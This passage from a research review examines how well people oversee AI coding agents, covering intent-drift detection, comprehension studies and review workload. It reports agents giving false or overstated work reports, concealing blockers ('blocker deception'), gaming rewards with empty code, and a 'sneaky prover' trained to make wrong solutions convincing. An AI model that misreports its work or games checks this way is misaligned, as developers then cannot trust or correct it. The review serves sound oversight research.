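Researchers also tend to measure finished tasks. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring verifiability too, meaning how often a person's verdict on an agent's output agrees with the correct one. If reviewers judge 100 changes and get 80 right, verifiability is 0.8. An agent could raise this number by making its mistakes easier to see, even if it made just as many. But the score can also be high when reviewers catch no mistakes. If 90 of the 100 changes were sound, a reviewer who approved everything would score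 0.9.

### Short and simple code

Wang and colleagues found that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than the reference solutions, even at high success rates. Length is only a rough guide to how hard a patch is to understand, since the extra lines may handle errors that the reference doesn't handle. But someone still has to read the extra lines, and even the agents that Balepur and colleagues tested compared code less accurately as it got longer.

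Training agents to write readable code is harder than telling them to write less, because the reward has to measure readability. If another model judges readability, its scores may partly reflect the code's length. Using an automatic analyzer to set the reward pushes agents toward short or even empty code, because there is nothing in it to flag. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, quotes one security project's finding that "models learn that generating no code is always 'secure'".

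*Groupwise Agentic Grading* describes a way to avoid the empty-code problem. An evaluating agent inspects the attempts that passed the tests, runs further checks and ranks the attempts by quality. The trainers then reduce the credit given to the weaker ones. An empty change would fail the tests, so it would never be ranked. The method still depends on how the evaluating agent judges quality, which may not match what a tired developer finds easy to follow.

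It is unknown whether training models to write readable, maintainable code would help people. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no well-documented study that rewarded a model for such code and then measured the result with independent instruments.

### Staying within the request

Researchers have done much more to test whether agents do what developers asked. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta that looks for intent drift, where an agent's code differs from what the developer asked for. An agent may ignore an instruction or make changes nobody requested. Some unrequested changes are welcome, such as adding a missing safety check, so ARCTIC penalizes only those that are risky or clearly out of scope.

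ARCTIC reconstructs the purpose of a change and compares it with the code. In the paper's example, a change adds a five-second timeout to a call to an outside service. A summary would mention the timeout, but the purpose is to "prevent the application from hanging when the API becomes unresponsive". (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) The paper's example ends there, so to illustrate the remaining steps, suppose that the outside service takes deposits for the clinic and that the agent has also made the software retry a failed payment up to three times.

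| Step | What ARCTIC reads | Hypothetical result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infer the intent | The developer's conversation with the agent, the diff's description and linked documents, but not the code | Keep the booking page from hanging when the payment service doesn't respond |
| Translate the code back into plain language | The code, but not the conversation or the description | Gives each payment request five seconds; repeats a failed request up to three times |
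| Score the drift from 0 to 100 | The intent and the translation | 45, moderate drift: the page can still hang for 20 seconds, and a retry might charge a patient twice |
| Rank the regions that need a human eye | The code, its surrounding files and the diff's description | The retry loop comes first, as a correctness error |

After the developer deletes the retries, the drift is low and ARCTIC highlights no regions, so the developer can attest that the diff is correct and land it without waiting for a colleague's review.

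The first step excludes the code and the second excludes the conversation, which reduces the risk that ARCTIC attributes the agent's choices to the developer. The separation is incomplete because the conversation includes the agent's replies, and the agent may have written the diff's description. If the agent wrote in that description that retries make payments more reliable, ARCTIC could infer that the developer wanted retries, and the score would not reflect the drift.

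Maddila and colleagues tested each part against human judgments. To test the predictions of intent, a team member wrote down the true purposes of 121 AI-generated diffs. ARCTIC's predictions had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means finding every purpose and inventing none. A simpler, single-prompt version scored 0.84 while processing less than a sixth as much text.

For drift, people and ARCTIC scored 118 diffs spread fairly evenly over five levels, and they chose the same level for 64.4% of the diffs. Most disagreements were small, so a measure of agreement that gives more weight to large ones came out at 0.907, where 1 is perfect. ARCTIC was good at recognizing the best and worst diffs, but it correctly placed only 35% of those with moderate drift and 36% of those with significant drift. Developers need the most help with these two levels, since they would probably notice a complete failure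 themselves. The hypothetical retry loop falls in the moderate range.

The ranking of regions, called Spotlight, is the weakest part. It concentrates on correctness, security and performance because Meta's human reviewers do. Security accounted for 19.1% of human review comments in Meta's data but 2.0% of comments from its existing AI reviewer, which wrote far more about best practices. On 208 diffs with a known problem, Spotlight detected that a comment was needed in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for the existing reviewer. One of its top five findings pointed to the right place in about 10% of cases, compared with 3% for the existing reviewer. A person who read only the highlighted regions would therefore have missed most of the known problems.

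Spotlight also raises more false alarms than the paper suggests. The benchmark included 90 clean diffs. If the overall scores are simple averages, Spotlight flagged about 38% of these, while the existing reviewer flagged about 5%. Some of Spotlight's improvement on problematic diffs must then come from commenting more often.

Meta introduced ARCTIC gradually in spring 2026. Engineers approved the inferred intent in 101 of 112 ratings. Maddila and colleagues compared successive versions of 193 diffs and found that drift fell by 11.8 points on average. It fell 5.76 points more among diff authors who saw the score than among those who didn't (p = 0.026 on a one-sided test, or about 0.05 on the more usual two-sided test). Showing the score may well help, but this comparison can't establish that, because diff authors chose whether to use the interface that displayed the score, and more careful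 people may have chosen it.

Meta has attributed no defects to diffs that went through self-review, but engineers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard diffs. One would expect a lower rate, since only diffs that had passed ARCTIC's checks could skip advance review. The difference could be chance, because 0.33% is one diff in 300 and only 78 developers completed a self-review in a week. Still, ARCTIC is better evidence that a system can often work out what a developer wanted than that its approval can replace a colleague's.

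### Recording reasons and rejected alternatives

A change can do exactly what the developer asked and still damage the design. Casserini and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the 'Diff'*, call the buildup of such damage agentic entropy, a growing divergence between what agents do and the architecture people intended. In their example, a web application requires all database access to go through one dedicated layer. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalog by adding a cache, which keeps copies of frequently used data. The agent fills the cache by querying the database directly. The tests pass and the catalog gets faster, so a reviewer who sees only the changed lines has little reason to object. ARCTIC might also score the change as well aligned, since the user got the cache.

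Casserini and colleagues propose that people write down the system's design rules in machine-readable form, record the agent's plans and actions, and display both as a graph of linked steps. A plan might state, for example, that the agent chose a direct query because it has lower latency. Software would flag steps whose stated reason conflicts with a rule. Reviewers would have to be able to reconstruct the main steps themselves, and repeated failure would signal that their understanding was declining. Casserini and colleagues report no test of whether the graph helps reviewers.

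It also relies on the agent having written down its real reason, which it may not have done. For the cache, a simpler check would be enough. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading application of about 9,000 lines that Weber built with an AI assistant, without writing any code by hand. One automated test counts the places where the user interface bypasses the intended layers, and fails if a change adds another. A test like that would catch the database query whatever the agent's reasons were.

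Recording the reasons for a decision is more useful when the decision is right at the time but might not stay right. Weber suggested moving the scoring rules into a separate module. The assistant called this over-engineering, so the rules stayed duplicated in each screen. The same afternoon, Weber added a second way of grading. The copies became inconsistent, and about 15 screens silently showed wrong or empty results. If the team had noted that it rejected a separate module because there was only one grading method, everyone would have known when to reconsider.

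The project later adopted such records, which state the assumptions behind a decision and what should prompt a second look. In one case, a recorded assumption came up, as intended, when a later change called it into question. In another, an unrecorded assumption about question identifiers had let edits to one exam appear in a different exam, even though several hundred tests passed. The two incidents suggest that the records are worth keeping, although they can become outdated, as context files do, and an agent could write a plausible reason after the fact.

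### Reporting obstacles and unfinished work

The main objection to the fourth position is that an agent's closing message can be clear but false. Clarity may even do harm in that case, because a developer who would have investigated a confusing message accepts a clear one.

False claims are common in agents' reports on their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

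Many of these claims accompanied real work. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted to update was unchanged. In another, an agent added calls to set up missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. But the setup routine discarded every command because each began with a comment. Both reports were easy to understand, even though they were wrong.

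Users had to find these errors themselves. Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, though half the cases took less than 5.6 minutes. These figures exclude the time users spent thinking and false claims they never noticed.

Agents' reports of how much they have read are also unreliable, which matters for the third position. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files for each task fit into the models' context windows, the amount of text they can process at once. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

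Even by that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They admitted the gap in 152 of these, failed to mention it in 213 and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. In 80% of the incomplete runs, therefore, a person relying on the agent's report would have thought the review was more thorough than it was. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

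Newer models aren't necessarily better at reporting on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, which it calls "blocker deception". On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, the models scored about the same as their predecessor.

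OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced the omissions. This supports the fourth position's claim that the problem lies partly in how companies instruct their agents, so the same model could report less completely in a product without those instructions.

Independent checking can help too. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the session. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. GPT-6 Astra, the model the detector runs on, found only 60% when they simply asked it to look for such claims. Yang and colleagues also decided which claims counted as unfaithful, so the detector might do less well by someone else's standard. Still, the result suggests that a separate program can catch most false claims as long as the company keeps a full record of what the agent did.

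Pull request descriptions need the same scrutiny. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents write them without human oversight and that reviewers use them to learn what a change is for.

### Stopping at checkpoints

Reports come after the work, when changing course is hard. Wang and colleagues want agents to stop earlier, when they face a real choice or are about to commit to something, and let the user decide. They say the field does not yet have a principled way to identify these points.

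Weber's grading project shows how a checkpoint can fail when it is only a convention. On the fifth day, the project introduced a rule that every change should go through a separate branch and a pull request, but nothing enforced it. While repairing the broken screens that day, the assistant proposed, edited and committed changes over many steps in a single turn. Only 5 of the day's 39 code commits had the written specification that the process called for, and eight interface revisions went in without a test. Weber and colleagues say that the lapse was plain in the record afterward but that nobody could see it as it happened.

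The next day Weber replaced the preference with a guard that blocked the assistant from writing to the main branch, so its work had to stop at a pull request. Of the next 27 code changes, 26 had a test and 22 had a specification. This is one developer's before-and-after comparison, and Weber knew about the lapse and may have paid closer attention afterward. The mechanism is still convincing, because an assistant that can't write to the branch can't gradually stop following the rule over many small steps.

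The grading application had always had such a gate. It records an AI-suggested score only after a teacher accepts or changes it. Weber and colleagues note the irony that they had protected exam grades this way but not the code that handled them.

A gate makes the assistant wait, but it doesn't ensure that anyone understands the assistant's work. At Weber's gate, automated tests ran and the developer tried the software on real data, but did not review the code line by line. These checks were enough to confirm that a screen worked, but they would not have prepared the developer to explain how it worked, which is what Bodkin and colleagues would ask in an audit.

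### Explaining and quizzing on request

Several developers now ask agents to teach them the code. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026), a design engineer at Notion, describes a command that produces an explanation of each change. The explanation starts with background on the existing system, gives the purpose of the change, and then goes through the code in an order that makes sense to a reader instead of alphabetically by file. Litt reads it before reading the changed code.

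Each explanation ends with a five-question quiz. Litt won't send code to anyone else before passing it, and does the same when reviewing other people's code. This is stricter than the "explain test" because Litt has to answer specific questions rather than just feel ready. It also slows the work to a pace Litt can follow. Alderson, another developer, uses a simpler version, a prompt that asks the agent for five questions of increasing difficulty about the codebase and then an explanation of any wrong answers.

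A picture can help more than further text. In *Interactive explanations*, Willison had an agent write a program that draws word clouds. The agent reported that the program used "Archimedean spiral placement", which Willison found unhelpful. A walkthrough of the code explained the structure but not how the placement worked. Willison then asked for an animation, which made the method clear by showing a box trying one position after another, moving outward in a spiral until it no longer overlapped an existing word. Willison (2026) also passes on a tip from Nathan Baschez, who asks a model to write each plan twice, once in technical detail for itself and once as an entertaining essay for the person.

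Litt also builds small environments for exploring a system, including a debugger for stepping through a program written in a logic language. A debugger shows what the program actually does, whereas an animation that an agent writes separately might show the agent's interpretation of the code, which could be wrong. A quiz has the same weakness. If the agent has misinterpreted its own change, the answer key may contain the same error, and the developer would pass by learning something false.

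None of these developers measured whether the methods improved their understanding. Litt's goal is also broader than catching errors. Litt argues that agents are getting better at checking their own work, but that people still need to understand a system to come up with good ideas for what to do next.

### Training a model to be checkable

Litt and Willison ask for clarity after a model has finished its work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train models to produce clearer output. As an example of the problem, they described a sorting program that a highly capable AI had made efficient but unreadable, but their experiments used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

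A model was first trained only to get the right answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and, later in training, largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two phases:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
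2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. In the sneaky role, it had to write incorrect ones that the verifier would accept.

In the version that worked best, they subtracted the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution that scored 0.3 above average earned the helpful prover +0.3 if it was correct and −0.3 if it was wrong, and the reverse for the sneaky prover. A solution that scored no better than average earned either prover −1. They then trained the next verifier partly on the latest deceptive solutions, which made it harder to fool.

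After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. Surprisingly, writing for a small verifier also made solutions clearer to people. But training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

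Legibility reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the checkable model's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. A company competing to sell the most capable coding agent would be reluctant to accept that large a drop.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check, while keeping the same answer. Training penalized the translator for making the solver's wrong answers convincing. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found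 the translations easier to check.

The sneaky prover strengthens the main objection. In a pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws, contractors became worse at spotting its errors as its training went on. Its mistakes became subtler, and the rest of each solution became sounder. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different prompts, so the same training taught it to write clear solutions, both correct and false. The safeguard was a verifier trained on examples whose answers the researchers knew.

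That safeguard is harder to build for software. A mathematics problem has a single answer, and a translator is faithful if it keeps that answer. A translator for code would have to turn a tangled program into a readable one that behaves the same way on every input, but tests can check only some of those inputs. The clinic's refund rule might also have no known right answer until somebody decides what the rule should be.

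Researchers have made more progress when the checker is a conventional program. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a model to write code along with the annotations a program verifier needs to prove that the code meets a specification. The verifier identifies which parts of the proof failed and where. This feedback is a much more dependable training signal than a small neural network can provide, but the verifier doesn't require sensible names or a simple structure, so a model could satisfy it with code that nobody at the clinic could follow.

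## Do people understand less when agents write the code?

All four positions assume that people understand less of a program when agents write it. Writing code forces people to think about it, but people also forget code they wrote themselves, and a developer who types less could spend the saved time reading. A few experiments have tested this assumption, and in all of them, some people finished a task with AI without understanding the result well. Whether they would have understood it better without AI depends on what they were building and what the researchers measured.

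### A game that students had to explain

In the most direct test, *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students at two US colleges 50 minutes to build a browser game. The game was a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or a column. The students worked in three files: HTML for the page's structure, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for the rules of the game.

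Half the students, chosen at random, used a coding agent that edited their files directly. They could inspect each edit and accept or reject it, and the agent summarized what it had done. The other half used a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Balepur and colleagues gave the second group a restricted chatbot partly because participants who are supposed to work without AI often use it anyway.

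The instructions did not mention a test. After submitting the game, each student answered 12 questions about their own program, three of each of four types. They could no longer see the program, except for snippets in the questions. Since every program was different, a language model wrote the questions for each one, partly from fixed templates.

| What the student had to do | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's *d* |
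| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Select the names that appear in their code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Pick their own code from two snippets that do the same thing | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Predict what would happen if a piece of code changed | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Across the four rows, scores average about 67% for agent users and 84% for chatbot users. The overall gap had a Cohen's *d* above 0.8, meaning the two groups' averages were more than 0.8 standard deviations apart. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.8 puts the average agent user below nearly four in five chatbot users.

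The biggest gap, in recognizing one's own code, is probably the least important for oversight. Agent users did barely better than chance, but people naturally remember lines they typed, and a developer can look the code up. The gap on questions about the code's purpose matters more, because participants could see the code when answering. Someone who can't say what a function does while looking at it will struggle to review a change to it. Part of this gap may reflect general skill, though, since the chatbot users had just spent most of an hour working out how CSS and JavaScript behave.

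The two groups did equally well at predicting the effects of a change, which is close to what a reviewer has to do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users still learned how the game behaved. The first explanation isn't very convincing, because both groups got about a quarter of the questions wrong. This result is a good reason not to call the loss a general collapse of understanding.

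Agent users also finished sooner, so they spent less time with their programs. They could have used the rest of the 50 minutes to read the code, but they had no reason to. The experiment therefore measures what happens when people use an agent and stop once the program works, as many people probably do.

### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own programs. They had to let a player win by taking all four corners, color the two symbols differently and add a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot, and the agent users first had a short warm-up with it.

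Agent users had done better on the original task, so they started from more complete programs, but they were not clearly better at extending them. Their estimated overall advantage was 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better, so the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial difference in either direction. Balepur and colleagues fitted a simplified statistical model to separate two opposing effects. In that model, better starting programs raised agent users' scores by about 18 points, and weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. The comprehension estimate is less reliable than the overall result because the researchers randomly assigned the tool, not the level of understanding.

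Using the agent also hid differences in skill. Among chatbot users, students who knew more about web development at the start built better games. Among agent users, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the quality of the game, but it still predicted how well students understood the game. An instructor or manager who looked only at the finished programs could not have told which students could explain theirs.

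The agent users knew their understanding was incomplete. They rated it lower than chatbot users rated theirs, and across both groups, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher on the test. The agent users still preferred the agent, and one wrote, "I didn't have to think at all."

### Which agent users understood more

Balepur and colleagues also compared students within the agent group. Students could accept edits without looking at them by sending the next prompt. The six who did this averaged 0.615 on comprehension, while the seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 0.777. Both groups scored below the chatbot users' average of about 0.84.

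How students wrote their prompts also mattered. Most copied the requirements into the prompt and averaged 0.654. Nine translated the requirements into technical terms, for example by naming the HTML element that should hold a message, and averaged 0.743. The six who asked the agent to explain the codebase had the lowest average, 0.635. People often ask for an explanation when they are already lost, so this low average doesn't necessarily mean explanations are useless.

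Students whose JavaScript files were shorter and had a smaller share of comments also understood their code better. The result for comments is surprising, and several students said comments had made their code easier to extend.

These are all correlations in small, overlapping groups. Students who accepted edits file by file had also scored higher on the background quiz than those who accepted them automatically (0.714 against 0.603), so they may have understood more because they already knew more. A confused student might also keep asking for repairs, so confusion could have led to longer code rather than the reverse. The findings fit the case for legible code, but a proper test would randomly assign some agent users to receive shorter code or to approve each file separately.

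### Learning a skill

Understanding a program is different from learning a skill. A developer at the clinic could be an expert in JavaScript without knowing how the cancellation rules work, or know the rules well but be unable to use a new library. Reviewers need both, and using an agent could weaken either one.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, examined the second kind. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

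The AI group scored 17% lower (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010) and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them. That makes sense, and it suggests that people who use AI get less practice at debugging, the skill they most need when an agent's code fails.

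More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic's post about the study describes them as mostly junior. The average score was lower with AI at every level of experience, but some levels had very few participants.

The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Twelve participants asked conceptual questions, requested explanations along with code, or had the AI write code and then questioned it about the result. These groups averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz. Another twelve relied on the AI to write or debug the code, and their groups averaged between 24% and 39%. However, participants chose how to work, so more capable or curious people may simply have asked better questions.

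*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same criticism and describes conflicting results from outside programming. In a supervised trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once it was gone. In a separate set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. AI assistance doesn't always harm learning, but people in these studies tended to learn less when the AI did the part they were supposed to practice. None of the studies randomly assigned people to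 different ways of using AI.

Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, because their participants had to think about what to ask and an agent requires less of that. They did not test this.

### Changing a program somebody else wrote

Most professional work involves changing an existing codebase, where the evidence of harm is weaker. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. Each student added one feature without AI, then a similar one with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the codebase, such as which files a change would affect or what removing a block of code would do.

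With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the task in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their average comprehension score barely changed, from 52% without Copilot to 48% with it (*p* = 0.59). Eight of the 15 students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but earned 5 of 15 points for comprehension.

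Copilot may still have reduced understanding, because an experiment with 15 people could easily have missed a moderate decline. The students also always used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, and that familiarity could have hidden a loss. Fatigue might have had the opposite effect, since each session lasted nearly two hours. But Qiao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which developers modified an unfamiliar codebase and understood it about equally well with and without AI.

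The most plausible explanation for why these results differ from the game experiment's is that the people without an agent were doing different work. Balepur's chatbot users wrote nearly the whole program, so they had designed the code the questions were about. Qiao's students worked in somebody else's code in both conditions, and even without Copilot they understood only about half of what the questions covered, so they had less understanding to lose. If this explanation is right, people lose the most understanding when an agent writes new code that they would otherwise have written themselves and known well.

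On average, the students who understood the application best went back 10.8 times to inspect the code after writing or inserting some of it, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They spent 8% of their time looking at Copilot's responses, while the others spent 24%. As in the game experiment, stronger programmers may simply have checked more. But the result suggests that people understand code less well from reading what an AI writes about it than from reading the code itself.

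| | Balepur and colleagues | Shen and Tamkin | Qiao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 54 students | 52 programmers | 15 graduate students |
| AI tool | Agent that edits files | Chat assistant | Copilot |
| Comparison | Chatbot with generic snippets | No AI | No AI, always first |
| What the test covered | The person's own new program | A new library | An existing codebase |
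| Score with the tool | About 67%, against 84% | 17% lower | 48%, against 52% |

### Developers who know they are skipping it

Interviews suggest that many developers notice their loss of understanding and accept it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One said of agent-written code that "my understanding of it is very surface level". This developer once wanted to change something as small as a font size and first spent quite a while working out the code.

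The developers rarely watched agents work, and several had found substitutes for reading everything the agents produced: checking the agent's plan and assuming that it had followed the plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimming summaries and function names for anything odd. When they didn't know a library or language, they trusted the agent. Even reading all the code can leave a reviewer with little basis for judging it. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

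Developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues' decisions depend on someone knowing exactly how the code behaves. Another let agents run freely on prototypes. Haldar recommends a similar policy, in which teams choose how much understanding to give up. But developers can only do this well if they can tell in advance which code will matter.

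*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* draws on interviews with 20 practitioners at 12 organizations and a survey of 80 more. It lists comprehension debt among the six main challenges of building coding agents. It also describes an emerging alternative to reducing this debt, in which teams keep the specifications, tests and infrastructure needed to rebuild the software on demand, so they would postpone understanding the code indefinitely.

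The interviews show that some experienced developers deliberately postpone understanding the code. They don't show how common this is, since people who volunteer to talk about agents may be unusually enthusiastic or careful. None of the interviews measured understanding, so they also don't show how much of it these developers lose.

### Confidence without understanding

Other people skip evaluation without noticing. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, most of them students. One knew that they were not checking the agent's work and called this "more of a discipline problem". Another said that when they were busy, they might not realize they were skipping the check.

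The researchers then observed 36 people using a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions had warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

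Participants did something beyond running the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of what they did could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent's code for totaling a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the fault, but in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant.

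Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents, possibly because choosing the right test takes some understanding of what the program should do and how it might go wrong. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people who often used agents did no better than those who didn't. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

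Participants were briefly more alert after a failure. When a hidden fault came right after a task whose checks had visibly failed, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came between the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

The Dissanayake and Balepur studies asked different questions, which may be why Dissanayake's participants seem less self-aware than Balepur's, who rated their own understanding fairly accurately. A person can know that they don't understand some code and still feel sure that it works, especially when the checks pass. This combination is bad for oversight because a developer who feels sure has no reason to look further.

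This experiment shows what people miss when they judge code they didn't write. Nobody in it wrote the code by hand, so it can't show that using an agent reduced anyone's understanding.

### What these experiments leave out

There is good evidence that people who build a small new program with an agent understand its code less than people who write it themselves. Several gaps in that evidence make it hard to say what this means for a company.

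Professionals may behave differently from students. They have more experience and may have to maintain the code for years, which gives them a reason to read it. But they also have deadlines, and the interviews suggest that many skim it. Shen and Tamkin's participants included professional developers, but they worked with a new library rather than software they were responsible for.

The tools were also much weaker than current agents. Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant based on an even older model. Better agents need fewer corrections, which gives people fewer occasions to look at the code. But these agents may also write clearer code and explain it better, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

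The experiments probably understate the problem because the programs were small. Agent users' JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, which would take less than 40 minutes to read carefully at 200 lines an hour. The students had time to read all of it and mostly chose not to. A developer whose agents produce thousands of lines a week doesn't have time to read them all, and the experiments provide little evidence about that situation.

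All the tests took place within hours of the work. Over several months, the gap in understanding could narrow as people forget code they wrote themselves, or widen as unread changes accumulate. Willison's experience of losing track of solo projects suggests that accumulation can outweigh forgetting, but it is one developer's account.

The most important missing comparison is between agent-written code and code written by a colleague. Balepur and colleagues compared agent users with people who wrote their own programs, but most developers on a team did not write most of the code they work with. If they understand an agent's code about as well as a colleague's, the individual reviewer has lost little understanding, even if the team has lost an author it could question.

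### A study that would settle it

A better study would follow professional developers at several companies for at least six months, working in their own codebases with the agents they normally use. For each developer, the researchers would pick upcoming components of similar size and randomly choose how to build each one:

- the developer writes it, with AI help limited to syntax
- the developer directs an agent and reviews its code
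- a colleague writes it, with the same limits on AI, and the developer reviews it.

Outside examiners who didn't know how each component was built would question the developer after a week and again after six months. They would ask why the component is designed as it is, what would break if a given part changed, and where a planted fault is. The developer would then make one change to the component without an agent and another with one, since most developers will have an agent when they work. The examiners would check both whether each change worked and whether it fitted the existing design, because, as in Naur's compiler example, a change can work without fitting the design.

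The researchers would also have to question the rest of the team, since the team as a whole could pass a comprehension audit even if the developer who approved the code could not.

Such a study would need more people than the existing experiments had. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two separate groups, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 / *d*².

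Detecting a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations requires about 25 people per group, roughly the number in Balepur's experiment and in Shen and Tamkin's. A moderate difference of 0.5 requires 64 per group, and a small one of 0.3 requires about 178. Having each developer build components in all three ways would reduce these numbers, because the researchers could compare each developer's results across the three. But some developers would change jobs before the second test.

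Keeping agents out of the first and third conditions would also be hard. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, between 25% and 35% of participants used AI despite instructions not to, even though the sessions were short. Over six months, the researchers would need recordings of how people worked, and companies might not want to give up the speed agents provide.

Each possible result would point to a different remedy. If developers knew their own components best but knew agent-written and colleague-written ones equally well, the main loss would be that agent-written components have no human author who knows them well, and teams would need to have somebody study each important component in depth. If developers knew agent-written components less well than their colleagues' components, the problem would lie in the code or in how people review it, which would favor making agents' work more legible.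 If developers could explain little of the code but still made sound changes with an agent's help, the case for having people understand the specifications instead of the code would be much stronger.

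## Does human review keep up as the volume of code grows?

Most of the students in the game experiment had time to read their code but chose not to, whereas reviewers at a company may not have time. In September 2026, agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

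As the volume of code grows, reviewers may spend less time on each line, fewer people may know each part of the system, and reviewers may lose the skill to judge code. These problems need different remedies. If the clinic's two developers are short of time, they can move hours from other work to review. If one leaves, the other may still have the time and skill to review code well, but will be the only person who knows the billing code. Extra hours won't help much if neither developer can recognize a fault anymore.

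Researchers have mostly measured stand-ins for reading time, such as how many comments reviewers make and how long approval takes. They have a little indirect evidence on how many people know each part of a system. Nobody appears to have tracked the skill of working reviewers over several years.

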